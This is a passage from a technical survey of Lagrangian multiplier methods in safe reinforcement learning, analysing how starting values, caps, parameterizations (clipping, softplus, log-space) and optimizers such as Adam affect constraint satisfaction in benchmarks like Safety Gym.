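| 0.001 | 124 | 95 |
| 0.0001 | 1,237 | 951 |

The run has 500 batches, so at the smallest step size λ does not reach λ* from either starting value. In the other rows, starting at 1 reduces the summed gap by 1/η for any λ* above 1. This reduction equals less than one batch of violation at η = 0.035, but 29 batches at η = 0.001, or 20,000 unsafe steps at 20 episodes per batch. So the starting value matters a great deal only when the multiplier changes slowly. SafePO's multi-agent setting is an extreme case of a fast multiplier. It uses plain gradient steps with η = 0.78, so if the gap is in units of episode cost, one batch with a gap of 35 takes λ from 0.00001 to about 27.

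In practice the gap shrinks as λ approaches λ*, so the last stretch takes longer than the formula predicts. The gap can also be negative at first, because an untrained robot that barely moves may touch few hazards. λ then falls from a positive λ0 before the agent needs it. If the first batches have a cost of 5 per episode, λ falls by 0.7 per batch at η = 0.035, and a starting value of 1 reaches zero after two batches. At η = 0.001, λ falls by only 0.02 per batch.

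Once λ has caught up, it usually overshoots. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the delay makes the multiplier alternate between penalizing too little and overshooting badly. The paper is mainly about networks that output a separate multiplier for each state, but it notes that single-multiplier methods have the same instability. Its remedy includes a quadratic penalty on violations, which acts on the policy immediately, even while λ is still small.

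### Starting high

*Safety-Gymnasium* advises that a higher starting value makes exploration safer but may hinder task completion, while a lower one delays the search for safe policies. It reports no experiment to support this, but the mechanism is plausible. At λ0 = 10, cost has 91% of the weight in the normalized objective. An agent that has not yet learned to earn reward can satisfy this objective by hardly moving. The Doggo agents of Ray and colleagues similarly stayed safe without achieving anything.

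How long the agent stays in this state depends on how fast λ can come down. It falls by at most η × d per update, so the return to λ* takes at least

(λ0 − λ*) / (η × d)

updates. With a limit of 25 and a λ* of 1, a start at 10 needs at least 11 batches at η = 0.035 and at least 360 at η = 0.001, most of the run. A limit of 10 would raise the second figure to 900. The two kinds of error are therefore not equally expensive. At η = 0.001, a start that is too low by 1 costs the running example about 29 batches of violation, and a start that is too high by 1 costs at least 40 batches of excessive caution.

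When the cost limit is zero, λ can never fall, because the constraint gap is then just the cost, which is never negative. As λ rises, the policy updates put more and more weight on the constraint and ignore the task. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses this argument to explain why such extreme limits seldom cause oscillation. Because λ cannot fall, training with a zero limit also can never correct a starting value that was too high.

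It is less clear whether a high starting value only delays learning or can prevent it. Once the agent stands still, its cost is zero, so λ falls as fast as it can and the agent again has an incentive to seek reward. But by then PPO may have reduced the randomness of the agent's actions so much that it rarely finds a rewarding one. Nobody seems to have tested this in Safety Gym by raising only λ0.

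### Starting exactly at the optimal value

Stooke and colleagues pointed out that λ may drift away from λ* even if it starts there, because each iteration optimizes the policy only partly. λ* is the right value for a fully trained policy, but the costs of partly trained policies can be far above or below the limit, and each of these gaps changes λ. The upward pressure on cost also changes as the agent gets better at earning reward, so the multiplier that would hold the cost at the limit in batch 50 may differ from the one needed in batch 400.

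Starting λ at its correct value, λ*, still keeps the average cost over training no higher than the limit, provided λ also ends at λ*. This is because λ changes in proportion to the running total of the gaps between cost and limit, so over the whole run the gaps add up to zero, or to less than zero if λ was clipped at zero. However, a long violation can be cancelled out by a long period of over-caution, and the cost rate would not show it.

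### A test of the starting value alone

Experiments that change only λ0 are rare. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) report the clearest one in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*. They first trained a policy offline, on a fixed set of recorded data, then continued training it in the simulator with a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. The cost limit was 20. They compared a multiplier that started at zero with one that started at a good value found by trial, which was 0.65 for a ball that circles an area (BallCircle) and 0.5 for a running car (CarRun). Both multipliers then followed plain dual ascent. Starting at zero led to significant violations and slower convergence, while the tuned start kept the cost under control.

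This agrees with the catch-up argument, but the set-up favoured the higher start. The policy already knew much of the task, so there was less reward learning for an early penalty to suppress. Before the online phase, Chen and colleagues had also re-estimated the critics in a way that encouraged bold exploration, which they say raised the early cost and made a suitable multiplier more necessary. The experiment shows that a starting value can be too low, but not how much one that is too high would hurt, because they tested none.

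Chen and colleagues found that an offline algorithm that learns its own multiplier arrived at about 1,500 for BallCircle, far above the 0.65 that the online phase needed. With a cost limit of 20 and an η of 0.035, λ would need more than 2,100 updates to fall that far, even if the policy incurred no cost. They call this a multiplier mismatch, and add that tuning the starting value by hand is difficult and that no theory predicts a good one.

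They therefore stopped looking for a good starting value and made the multiplier adapt faster. They used the three-term controller of Stooke and colleagues, but increased the proportional and integral gains while the recent average cost was above the limit and decreased them while it was below, keeping each gain between a tenth and ten times its initial value. They used the same parameters in every environment. The cost could still spike at the beginning of the online phase, but it came down quickly. On BallCircle, the agent reached a reward of 580 at a cost of 19.2 after 100 policy updates. The same agent with plain dual ascent took much longer to reduce its cost.

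### How much the optimal value varies

The sweep by Spoor and colleagues shows how hard it would be to guess λ0 from experience with other tasks. Each fixed multiplier was about 21% larger than the one before. For each task, they smoothed the final cost as a function of λ and took λ* as the point where the curve crosses the cost limit. In the first four tasks below, a simple robot moves around an arena, and in the other four, a simulated animal or humanlike body has to run without going too fast.

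| Task | λ* at a limit of 25 | Other limit | λ* at the other limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 10 | 1.07 |
| Goal | 2.31 | 10 | 4.67 |
| Button | 4.33 | 10 | 7.95 |
| Push | 0.73 | 10 | 2.24 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 400 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 400 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 400 | 0.79 |
| Ant | 1.28 | 400 | 0.61 |

At a limit of 25, the largest λ* is about six times the smallest. Across all limits the ratio is more than 100, although the 0.07 for Hopper is below the lowest multiplier in the sweep and is presumably an extrapolation. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raises λ* by a third in Circle and triples it in Push, so a λ* found at one limit is a poor estimate for another, even in the same task.

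Task difficulty doesn't reliably predict λ* either. In the first version of *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), which covered only the four navigation tasks, Spoor and colleagues observed that λ* rose with task complexity but dropped again on Push, the most complex task. Measuring λ* took about 5,750 processor core-hours per task, at roughly 23 per run.

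### Giving λ = 1 a fixed meaning

Part of the trouble is that λ* depends on the units of reward and cost, so λ0 has to change with them. The gradient correction of Stooke and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is meant to remove this dependence. With u for the cost weight λ / (1 + λ), the policy follows

(1 − u) ∇J_R − u β ∇J_C, where β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖.

The bars denote the length of a gradient. Because λ = 1 now gives reward and cost equal influence in any task, Stooke and colleagues called λ0 = 1 an obvious choice. Earlier theory had offered little guidance on the starting value.

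In the PointGoal1 test, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, the correction removed nearly all the differences between the runs. Without it, the three multipliers were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, and with tenfold rewards λ had not reached its full value by the end of training. Results on DoggoGoal2 were similar. All of these runs started with λ0 at zero, the only starting value that is equivalent at every reward scale. The tests therefore support the claim that a single set of gains can work at many reward scales, but they provide no evidence about starting at 1.

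In theory, with exact gradients and unlimited training, the correction should also make λ* equal to 1 in every task where the limit restricts the agent. When a policy has stopped changing, the two weighted gradients cancel, so they have the same length. Because β scales ∇J_C to the length of ∇J_R, the weighted lengths are (1 − u)‖∇J_R‖ and u‖∇J_R‖, which are equal only at u = 1/2, or λ = 1.

Spoor and colleagues used the correction in all their runs, and their λ* values range from 0.07 to 7.95. Noise is a likely reason for the difference, because sampling error makes estimated gradients longer. Smoothing β over iterations may also contribute, as may the fact that policies are still changing after 35 million steps. The values in the table therefore depend partly on the training procedure and don't measure reward per unit of cost. Still, 10 of the 16 are within a factor of two of 1, including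 6 of the 8 at a limit of 25. With gradient balancing, 1 looks like a sensible first guess for the starting value. Without it, a start of 1 might be far too high in one task and have almost no effect in another.

### Fixed and adaptive multipliers compared

Spoor and colleagues also compared a multiplier fixed at λ* with one updated by dual ascent and one updated by three-term (PID) control. The results for HalfCheetah and Ant differ sharply. Each cell gives return, then cost, averaged over ten seeds and the last 5% of training.

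| Task and cost limit | Fixed at λ* | Dual ascent | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

On HalfCheetah, the fixed multiplier comes close to the others at the tight limit and has by far the highest return at the loose one, though with a standard deviation of 1,972. On Ant at a limit of 25, its average return is strongly negative with a standard deviation of 6,697, which suggests that some of the ten runs collapsed completely. Its cost there is almost zero, so the penalty was much heavier than the limit required.

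The dual-ascent run on Ant started with a multiplier of 1.0, not far below the fixed value of 1.28, yet it reached a return of 3,387 with a standard deviation of only 23. The main difference is that its multiplier could fall when the cost was below the limit. This is some evidence that an early penalty of this size does little lasting harm if λ can fall afterwards. It is weaker evidence about a starting value of 10, from which λ has much further to fall.

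In all four running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, the fixed multiplier ended with a cost between 0.5 and 6.3, while dual ascent ended between 22 and 28. Even a well-chosen fixed multiplier can't adjust when the cost misses the limit. The power-plant experiments also favored adapting the multiplier. With fixed multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2, the agent violated its constraints heavily. With 0.4 and 0.5, which were close to the values the adaptive version learned, it did better but still violated them more often than the adaptive version did. The paper was promoting its own adaptive method, so this comparison is somewhat weaker evidence.

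Spoor and colleagues concluded that no method was best across tasks, or even across cost limits within a task. The first version of their paper was more favourable to adaptive multipliers, which matched the fixed λ* in two navigation tasks and beat it in the other two. They attributed this to learning proceeding very differently when the multiplier changes during training. The first version started λ at 0.001 and the revision started it at 1.0, but the revision also changed the minibatch size and the number of update iterations, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of λ0.

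Neither version varied the starting value or the step size. The revision also used only one setting for the controller, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. The lack of variation matters most for the controller, because such small gains make λ change very slowly. If the controller works on raw episode costs, a gap of 35 raises its integral term by 0.0035 per batch, so λ would need about 950 of the 1,750 batches to go from 1.0 to the 4.33 of the button task. For most tasks at a limit of 25, though, λ* is close to 1, so the controller started near it. The PID results might have been much worse with a starting value of zero.

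### Capping the multiplier

Many programs also set an upper limit, λ_max, and clip the multiplier there as well as at zero, mainly to prevent windup. If an agent incurs a cost of 300 per episode for its first 20 batches, then at η = 0.035, λ rises by 9.6 per batch and reaches about 190. Even if the agent then becomes perfectly safe, λ takes at least 219 batches to return to 1, nearly half of the run. With a cap of 10, it takes 11 batches.

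Stability is another reason to limit the multiplier. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) reverses the usual problem by minimizing a cost subject to a minimum level of task reward. An untrained agent always fails this constraint, so the multiplier grows until the agent learns the task. The paper warns that this can make learning unstable, because most algorithms with a separate policy network are especially sensitive to large values or large swings in them.

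If the cap λ_max is lower than λ*, the multiplier rises to λ_max and stays there, and the policy settles into the best behaviour for that multiplier, which still exceeds the cost limit. More training does not help, because λ cannot rise any further. In the button task of Spoor and colleagues, a multiplier of 4.33 corresponds to a cost of 25. With a cap of 4.33 and a cost limit of 10, the agent would probably still end up with a cost near 25. A cap also removes the guarantee on the running total of violations, because violations keep accumulating after λ stops rising.

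A safe cap is about as hard to choose as a good start. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a condition for methods that want safety to take priority over reward. The cap must be so large that even the smallest possible reduction in expected cost outweighs the largest possible gain in return. Return can change by at most R_max / (1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward per step and γ the discount factor. The smallest change in expected cost is about γ^T × H × P, where H is the smallest difference between two cost values, P the smallest probability of reaching a state, and T the number of steps until the agent gets there. The cap therefore has to be at least

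λ_max = R_max / ((1 − γ) × γ^T × H × P).

For rewards up to 1, costs of 0 or 1, γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and P = 0.01, the formula gives about 230 million. No program could train with a penalty that large, and a cost budget of 25 does not need such strict priority. The formula shows why a high cap is better in theory but a low one works better in training.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) proves that, under strong assumptions, the multipliers stay below a fixed bound throughout learning with high probability, even without a cap. The proof requires both the policy learner and the multiplier learner to do nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight on every stretch of episodes. If λ grew too large, the policy learner would have had to pass up, for a long stretch, ways of reducing cost that give up little reward, which contradicts this assumption.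 Deep networks have no such guarantee, and λ can climb for a long time before the agent learns to be safe.

Programmers tend to set the cap far above any plausible λ*. Spoor and colleagues used 100 for the PID multiplier, more than 12 times the largest λ* in their table. At K_I = 0.0001, λ could have reached that cap only if the average gap over the 1,750 batches had been more than 560, so it almost certainly never did. Such a high cap protects against a runaway multiplier but does little about ordinary overshoot. A tighter cap needs monitoring, but it is easy to see in the training log when it is too low, because λ stays at λ_max for many batches while the cost remains above the limit.

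## Keeping the multiplier non-negative: clipping, softplus and log-space

Plain dual ascent keeps the multiplier λ from going negative by clipping it at zero. Other implementations store an unconstrained raw parameter z and compute λ from it with a function that returns only positive values, usually softplus, λ = ln(1 + e^z), or the exponential, λ = e^z. With the exponential, z is the logarithm of λ, so this is called a log-space multiplier.

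Clipping, softplus and log-space all leave λ unchanged when the constraint gap is zero, so they have the same target λ*. They differ in how far λ moves for a given gap, and the difference is largest when λ is near zero, where many runs start.

### Clipping

Under plain dual ascent, a constraint gap of g adds η g to λ, whether λ is 0 or 50. The multiplier can start at exactly zero, return to it, and leave it again in a single update.

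Clipping also prevents λ from becoming so negative while the agent is under its cost limit that it responds late to a violation. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.035, λ starts at zero, and the agent's cost stays at 20 for 100 batches. Without clipping, the gaps would add up to −500 and λ would fall to −17.5. If the cost then jumped to 60, λ would take about 15 batches to become positive again. With clipping, λ would rise to 1.225 after the first batch at the higher cost.

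Some programs store the running total of gaps separately from λ. If they clip only the final λ, the total still sinks to −500 and the 15-batch delay comes back. The pseudocode for the three-term controller in Achiam's thesis avoids this by clipping the running total at zero after every update, and it also clips the sum of the three terms. A different mistake is to compute λ as max(0, z) inside the loss. Once z is negative, the gradient through that function is zero, so even a large violation can't raise z. The program has to take the step first and then clip.

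### Softplus, and the choice of loss

Softplus is nearly a straight line for large positive z and nearly e^z for very negative z. Its slope says how far λ moves when z moves a little:

dλ/dz = e^z / (1 + e^z).

Since e^λ = 1 + e^z, the slope can be written in terms of λ alone:

dλ/dz = 1 − e^(−λ).

The slope of softplus, dλ/dz, is 0.99 at λ = 5, so softplus behaves almost exactly like clipping there. The slope falls to 0.001 at λ = 0.001, where λ barely responds to changes in z.

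How often this factor enters depends on a line of code that few papers print. Deep-learning libraries minimize a loss, so the programmer has to write down a quantity whose gradient produces the multiplier update. One option is the loss −z g. Its gradient step adds η g to z, and the slope then converts the change in z into a change in λ:

change in λ ≈ η g (1 − e^(−λ)).

The other option is −λ g, with λ computed from z. The library now differentiates through the softplus, so the slope already appears in the step on z, which becomes η g (1 − e^(−λ)). Converting that step into a change in λ brings in the slope again:

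change in λ ≈ η g (1 − e^(−λ))².

Only the loss on λ gives the true gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to z. The gradient of the loss on z has the same sign and is zero at the same point, so it leads to the same λ* but changes λ faster when λ is small.

### Log-space

For λ = e^z the slope is λ itself. With the loss on z, the update is exact and simple:

λ_new = λ × e^(η g).

Each update multiplies λ by a factor instead of adding to it, a rule known in optimization as exponentiated gradient ascent. The factor is always positive, so λ never reaches zero. It can't start at zero either, because multiplication would leave it there. When the loss is written in terms of λ, the step on z is η g λ, and λ changes by roughly η g λ².

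The table gives the change in λ from one small gradient step, as a multiple of η g.

| λ | Clipping | Softplus, loss on z | Softplus, loss on λ | Log-space, loss on z | Log-space, loss on λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |

Softplus and log-space updates are practically the same when the multiplier is near zero. Above about 3, softplus behaves much like clipping, while the log-space multiplier moves faster the larger it gets.

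With the loss on z, a log-space multiplier needs less retuning of η than a clipped one when the units of reward or cost change. If rewards grow tenfold, clipping needs a tenfold η, but log-space can keep the same η and change only the starting value, because the same gap still changes the multiplier by the same percentage. If every cost is divided by 10, η has to be 10 times larger in log-space and 100 times larger with clipping. In log-space with the loss on λ, the step on z depends on λg, which is the penalty in units of reward, so η doesn't depend on the units of cost but has to shrink tenfold if rewards grow tenfold.

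The parameterization also affects the oscillations described earlier, because they depend on how fast the multiplier moves near λ*. With the loss on z, the effective step size there is η λ* in log-space and η (1 − e^(−λ*)) with softplus. At the λ* values that Spoor and colleagues measured, the same η in log-space would give an effective step size more than 100 times larger in the button task with a limit of 10 than in Hopper with a limit of 400. With softplus, the ratio is about 15. A log-space η that works well in one task could therefore be far too large or too small in another, unless the program also balances the gradients so that λ* stays near 1.

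### Climbing from 0.001 to 1

Suppose λ starts at 0.001, as in SafePO, and each update raises the stored number by exactly 0.035. Adam does roughly this while the gap between cost and limit stays positive, because it rescales each gradient by its recent size. Clipping stores λ itself, so reaching λ = 1 takes 0.999 / 0.035, or about 29 updates. In log-space, the stored number z has to rise by ln 1000, or 6.91, which takes about 197 updates. With softplus, z has to rise from −6.91 to 0.54, which takes about 213 updates.

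| Storage of the multiplier | Updates from 0.001 to 1 | Environment steps | Share of a 10-million-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 29 | 0.6 million | 6% |
| Log-space | 197 | 3.9 million | 39% |
| Softplus | 213 | 4.3 million | 43% |

For most of that time, the penalty is too small to matter. After 130 updates, or 2.6 million steps, the log-space and softplus multipliers are both still just below 0.1. PPO starts to discourage the action in the earlier example once λ passes 2/3, which takes 19 updates with clipping, 186 in log-space and 196 with softplus. In log-space or with softplus, PPO would therefore keep reinforcing a bad trade for well over a third of the run.

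If the running example's agent kept exceeding the limit by 700 unsafe steps per batch until λ reached 1, the total excess would be about 20,000 unsafe steps with clipping, 138,000 in log-space and 149,000 with softplus. A real agent's excess per batch would not stay constant, so the ratios between these totals are more informative than the totals themselves.

A higher starting value removes most of the delay. From 0.1, the log-space multiplier needs 66 updates to reach 1, and from 0.5 it needs 20. Starting from 0.001 instead of 0.01 makes almost no difference under clipping, but it adds another 66 updates for a log-space or softplus multiplier. To start a softplus multiplier at "zero", a program has to substitute a tiny number, because softplus gives exactly zero only at z = −∞. With 0.00000001, z starts at −18.4, and at 0.035 per update the multiplier would need 542 updates to reach 1, which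 is more than the whole run.

The starting multiplier can also be too high if a program assigns the requested λ0 directly to z. A setting of 0.001 then produces λ = 0.69 with softplus and λ = 1.001 in log-space. The program has to set z to the inverse instead, which is ln(e^λ0 − 1) for softplus and ln λ0 for log-space. Logging λ itself at the first update is enough to catch the error.

All of this assumes a fixed raw step. With plain gradient steps, the step is proportional to the gap, and the choice of loss matters far more. In the running example, the gap is 35 and η = 0.035, so a loss on z gives a raw step of 1.225, and λ goes from 0.001 to 1 in 6 updates in log-space and 7 with softplus. A loss on λ multiplies the step on z by the slope of λ with respect to z, which is 0.001 at the start, so both versions need roughly 820 updates. Even if the agent violated the limit at every one of the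 run's 500 updates, λ would end below 0.003. The penalty would have almost no effect, even though the code would look correct.

### When the multiplier has to fall

With the same fixed raw step of 0.035, now downward, the ranking depends on where λ starts.

| Change in λ | Clipping | Log-space | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 257 updates | 66 updates | 270 updates |
| 1 to 0.001 | 29 updates | 197 updates | 213 updates |

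A log-space multiplier recovers from a start that is too high about four times faster than a clipped one, because the first updates from λ = 10 each remove about 0.35 instead of 0.035. Softplus behaves like clipping at such high values, so it recovers no faster. This is some reason to prefer log-space for a cautious start at 5 or 10. A log-space multiplier also rises faster. Fifty updates of continued violation take it from 1 to 5.75, while a clipped one goes from 1 to 2.75.

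The slow descent from 1 to 0.001 does little harm in itself, because the log-space multiplier is down to 0.03 after 100 updates and a penalty that small hardly affects the policy. The larger problem is that z keeps falling for as long as the agent stays below the limit. If the agent complies for 300 updates, z falls by 10.5 and a multiplier that began at 1 ends near 0.00003. If the agent then finds a faster and riskier way to earn reward, the multiplier needs another 300 updates to return to 1, whereas a clipped multiplier would start from zero and need 29. Softplus has the same problem, since it also lacks the clip's protection against a long run of negative gaps.

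If the program holds z at or above ln 0.1, the log-space multiplier can always return to 1 within 66 updates, but the agent always faces a penalty of at least 0.1. Whether this permanent penalty matters depends on the task. In Hopper with a limit of 400, where Spoor and colleagues put λ* at 0.07, a floor of 0.1 would keep the agent somewhat more cautious than the limit requires.

### What programs use

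The off-policy Lagrangian method in the toolkit of Zhang and colleagues uses the clipped form.

Safety Starter Agents, the code that OpenAI released with Safety Gym, is the best-known example of softplus. It sets the starting z with the inverse softplus, so a requested start of 1 gives λ = 1. Its Lagrangian agents appear to define the loss on z and minimize it with Adam, which would make their updates close to the fixed-step arithmetic above. Starting at 1 avoids the long climb from near zero, so the softplus probably did little harm there. It could do a good deal of harm in a program that copied the softplus but started λ at 0.001.

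Log-space multipliers often come from SAC-Lagrangian methods, which build on soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic already has a learned weight, the temperature, on a reward for acting randomly. The temperature rises when randomness drops below a target and falls when it is above, so it is itself a multiplier on a constraint. Programmers commonly store its logarithm, so copying that code to add a safety cost gives a log-space λ by default. Log-space may suit the temperature but not λ, because the temperature is usually needed from the first update and seldom has to recover from near zero, whereas λ may have to.

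Language-model training offers a case with the loss on λ. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and co-workers introduced in 2023, trains a model to give helpful answers while a second learned score, for harmfulness, has to stay under a limit. Its multiplier update is

ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ J_C,

where α is the step size and J_C is the average harmfulness score, shifted so that positive values mean a violation. The extra λ on the right is the slope of the exponential, which enters because the loss is on λ. A multiplier that has fallen from 1 to 0.1 therefore responds about 100 times more weakly to the same violation.

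When λ is large, the update can make it grow out of control. With α = 0.1 and a steady violation of 1, the update multiplies λ by 1.1 at λ = 1, by 1.65 at λ = 5, and by 2.7 at λ = 10, which takes it to 27. The next update would multiply 27 by about 15. With the episode costs of Safety Gym, this would happen almost at once. At η = 0.035 and a gap of 35, λ would go from 1 to 3.4, then to about 220, and the next update would take it past what a standard 32-bit number can hold. This form needs a small step size, costs on a modest scale, and a cap low enough to limit this growth. The cap of 100 that Spoor and colleagues used with clipping would take effect too late.

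Papers often leave these details out, and code changes between releases. Anyone copying a multiplier learning rate should first check how the release it came from stores λ and which quantity appears in the loss.

### Several constraints and a softmax

A program with several costs can give each its own clipped, softplus or log-space multiplier. A recent alternative ties them together. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, trained a motion planner for self-driving cars against simulated traffic in which a few vehicles behave adversarially. The planner earns reward for progress and has separate limits on safety violations such as leaving the road. They compute all the weights at once from one fixed number α_R for reward and one raw variable ζ per cost:

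(λ_R, λ_1, ..., λ_M) = softmax(α_R, ζ_1, ..., ζ_M).

The softmax takes the exponential of each entry and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

With a single cost, the ratio of the cost weight to the reward weight is a log-space multiplier, λ = e^(ζ − α_R), and the cost weight is λ / (1 + λ). The softmax therefore combines log-space storage with division by 1 + λ. Its loss is defined on the weights, so the step on ζ includes a factor of u (1 − u), where u is the cost weight. This factor is small when u is near 0 or 1, so ζ moves slowly there under plain gradient steps.

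With several costs the constraints compete. The derivative of their dual objective with respect to ζ_k is

λ_k × (g_k − weighted average of all gaps),

where the average uses the current weights and counts reward as a gap of zero. Suppose that reward, collisions and leaving the road each have a weight of one third, and that the two violation rates exceed their thresholds by 0.30 and 0.05. The weighted average gap is 0.117. The raw variable for collisions rises, but the one for leaving the road falls, although the planner is breaking that limit too. Separate multipliers would both have risen. Nie and colleagues regard the concentration on the worst violation as an advantage, and prove that the scheme acts like a smooth version of penalizing only the largest one. It seems reasonable when the limits are roughly equal in importance and the worst violation is soon under control. If one limit is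 simply impossible to meet, its weight would keep growing at the expense of all the others.

The planner's score on a hard set of test scenarios rose from 77.45 to 80.05, and its gains on a benchmark of difficult interactions were larger. But the training method has many parts, and the ablations of the planner's objective remove the emphasis on rare severe failures and the terms that protect normal driving. None of them removes the softmax, so the results don't show whether separate multipliers would have done worse.

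### Multipliers that a network computes

Feasible Actor-Critic limits the expected future cost at every state instead of the average cost per episode, and it uses a network to output a separate multiplier for each state. In Zhang and colleagues' toolkit, this network ends in a softplus to keep the multiplier λ positive, and the loss is computed on λ.

The effect of an update follows from the same reasoning as before. Say that the gap at state x is g(x) and that the program takes a gradient step on the network's weights. The multiplier at any state y then changes by roughly

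η g(x) × (∇λ(x) · ∇λ(y)),

where ∇λ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. At x itself, the factor is the squared length of ∇λ(x). A softplus with a single raw parameter is the smallest possible case, since its squared gradient is the factor (1 − e^(−λ))² from earlier. In a full network the factor also depends on all the weights and varies from state to state. At other states the dot product is rarely zero, so correcting λ near an obstacle also changes it where the road is clear.

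*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* objects to gradient ascent on a multiplier network mainly because of this distortion, and describes two ways the network worsens oscillation. The network can spread a heavy penalty from a hazard to nearby safe states. When the policy changes and stops visiting a dangerous region, training on other states can also erase the penalty there, so the agent has to learn the danger again. In the paper's figures of a navigation task, a network trained by gradient ascent fails to separate obstacles from open ground, and at high speed it assigns a nearly uniform high risk to the whole arena.

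The proposed remedy treats the update as regression. It first computes a target for λ at each state, max(0, λ + ρF), where F is the predicted cost there and ρ is an adjustable penalty factor. It then trains the network towards these targets by squared error, taking five small gradient steps every 200 policy steps. In an ablation with five seeds, a variant that kept the quadratic penalty but updated λ by gradient ascent oscillated more, earned less return and was less safe.

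The reason for this result is less certain than the result itself. On the first of the five steps, the gradient of the squared error points in the same direction as gradient ascent, because the gap between target and output is ρ F. The two methods can therefore differ only through the later steps, the size of the step, or the clip inside the target. The clip may well matter. Gradient ascent keeps pushing the raw output of a softplus network down at safe states, which causes the same slow recovery as with a single softplus multiplier, but across the state space. A target clipped at zero is never negative, so the downward pull fades as λ gets small. The ablation does not separate these possibilities, and neither does the accompanying convergence proof, which assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and so leaves out the distortion in question.

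The toolkit's comparison of a clipped single multiplier with a softplus network is suggestive but confounded. Over the whole of training, the network had a lower share of unsafe steps on all six tasks. Its share was 2.1% against 9.1% for the clipped multiplier on balancing a pole, and 4.3% against 10.4% on pushing a cube with a robot arm, but the two were nearly equal on path tracking. The network's return was lower on the Safety Gym task, at 9.7 against 12.3.

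Part of this advantage may have come from the multiplier's starting value. A newly initialized network usually outputs a raw value near zero, which softplus turns into a multiplier of about 0.69, whereas the single multiplier started at 0. If the cost critic predicts 6 and the limit is 0.1, each update at the learning rate of 0.00001 adds about 0.00006, so the single multiplier needs about 12,000 updates to reach 0.69. Softplus would then have helped because it happened to supply a sensible starting value, even though it slows any later climb from near zero.

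None of these studies compares clipping, softplus and log-space on the same agent with the starting value, learning rate and all other settings held fixed, though such a comparison may exist elsewhere. The update counts above come only from the formulas, and it is uncertain how much of the difference would appear in a real agent's cost curves. A large effect is most likely when λ starts near 0.001 and the steps are small and fixed, and least likely when λ starts near 1, where softplus and log-space move it at between 0.4 and 1 times the speed of clipping.

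## Plain gradient steps, Adam and rules without a fixed step size

The fixed step of 0.035 in the climb from 0.001 to 1 stood in for Adam, the optimizer that most deep-learning programs use for network weights. Programmers often use Adam for the multiplier too, since that takes one line of code. The step size η has a different meaning under Adam, and a value that is fast under plain ascent can be very slow under Adam.

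### What Adam does to a single number

Adam keeps two running averages for every number it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square. For a clipped multiplier the gradient is just the constraint gap g, so at update k

m_k = 0.9 m_(k−1) + 0.1 g_k

v_k = 0.999 v_(k−1) + 0.001 g_k²

with the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − 0.9^k and 1 − 0.999^k. With m̂ and v̂ for the results, the update is

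λ_new = max(0, λ + η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The clip at zero is not part of Adam. The program applies it afterwards.

At Adam's first update, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so Adam changes λ by η, in the direction given by the sign of the gap. In the running example, where the gap is 35 and η is 0.035, plain ascent raises λ by 1.225 and Adam raises it by 0.035. With a gap of 1, both rules would add 0.035. With a gap of 100, plain ascent would add 3.5 and Adam would still add 0.035.

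While the gap stays at 35, every later Adam step is also 0.035, so λ needs 124 batches to climb from zero to the button task's 4.33. Plain ascent at η = 0.001 also takes 124 batches. When the gap is constant at g, Adam at rate η behaves like plain ascent at rate η / g.

Adam makes η depend less on how the program measures cost. Dividing every cost by 10 requires an η 100 times larger under plain ascent but only 10 times larger under Adam, because the size of the gap cancels. If one program measures cost per time step and another per episode, their multipliers, which moved at speeds 1,000 times apart under plain ascent, would move at the same speed under Adam. For the same reason, Adam cancels much of the slope factor that slows a softplus or log-space multiplier when the loss is on λ. Adam does not correct for the units of reward, so multiplying rewards by 10 still requires an η 10 times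 larger.

The drawback is that the penalty no longer rises faster when the violation is worse. An agent 100 unsafe steps over the limit gets the same increase as an agent one step over.

Adam also magnifies small errors near the limit. Once the policy meets the limit on average, most of the remaining gap is sampling noise. Plain gradient steps shrink with that noise, but Adam rescales it to steps of about η. When v̂ reflects only noise, 100 updates at η = 0.035 would typically move λ up or down by about 0.35, whether the noise in the measured cost is 7 units or 0.7. The policy's reaction to the change in λ would pull λ back, so the real drift should be smaller.

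### Averages that last as long as the run

Adam's averages decay with each update, regardless of how many environment steps it covers. The average of squared gaps has a memory of roughly 1,000 updates, but the running example has only 500. At the last update, the first squared gap still has 61% of the weight of the newest one. So v̂ is close to a plain average of the squared gaps over the entire run, and large early gaps slow the multiplier for the rest of training.

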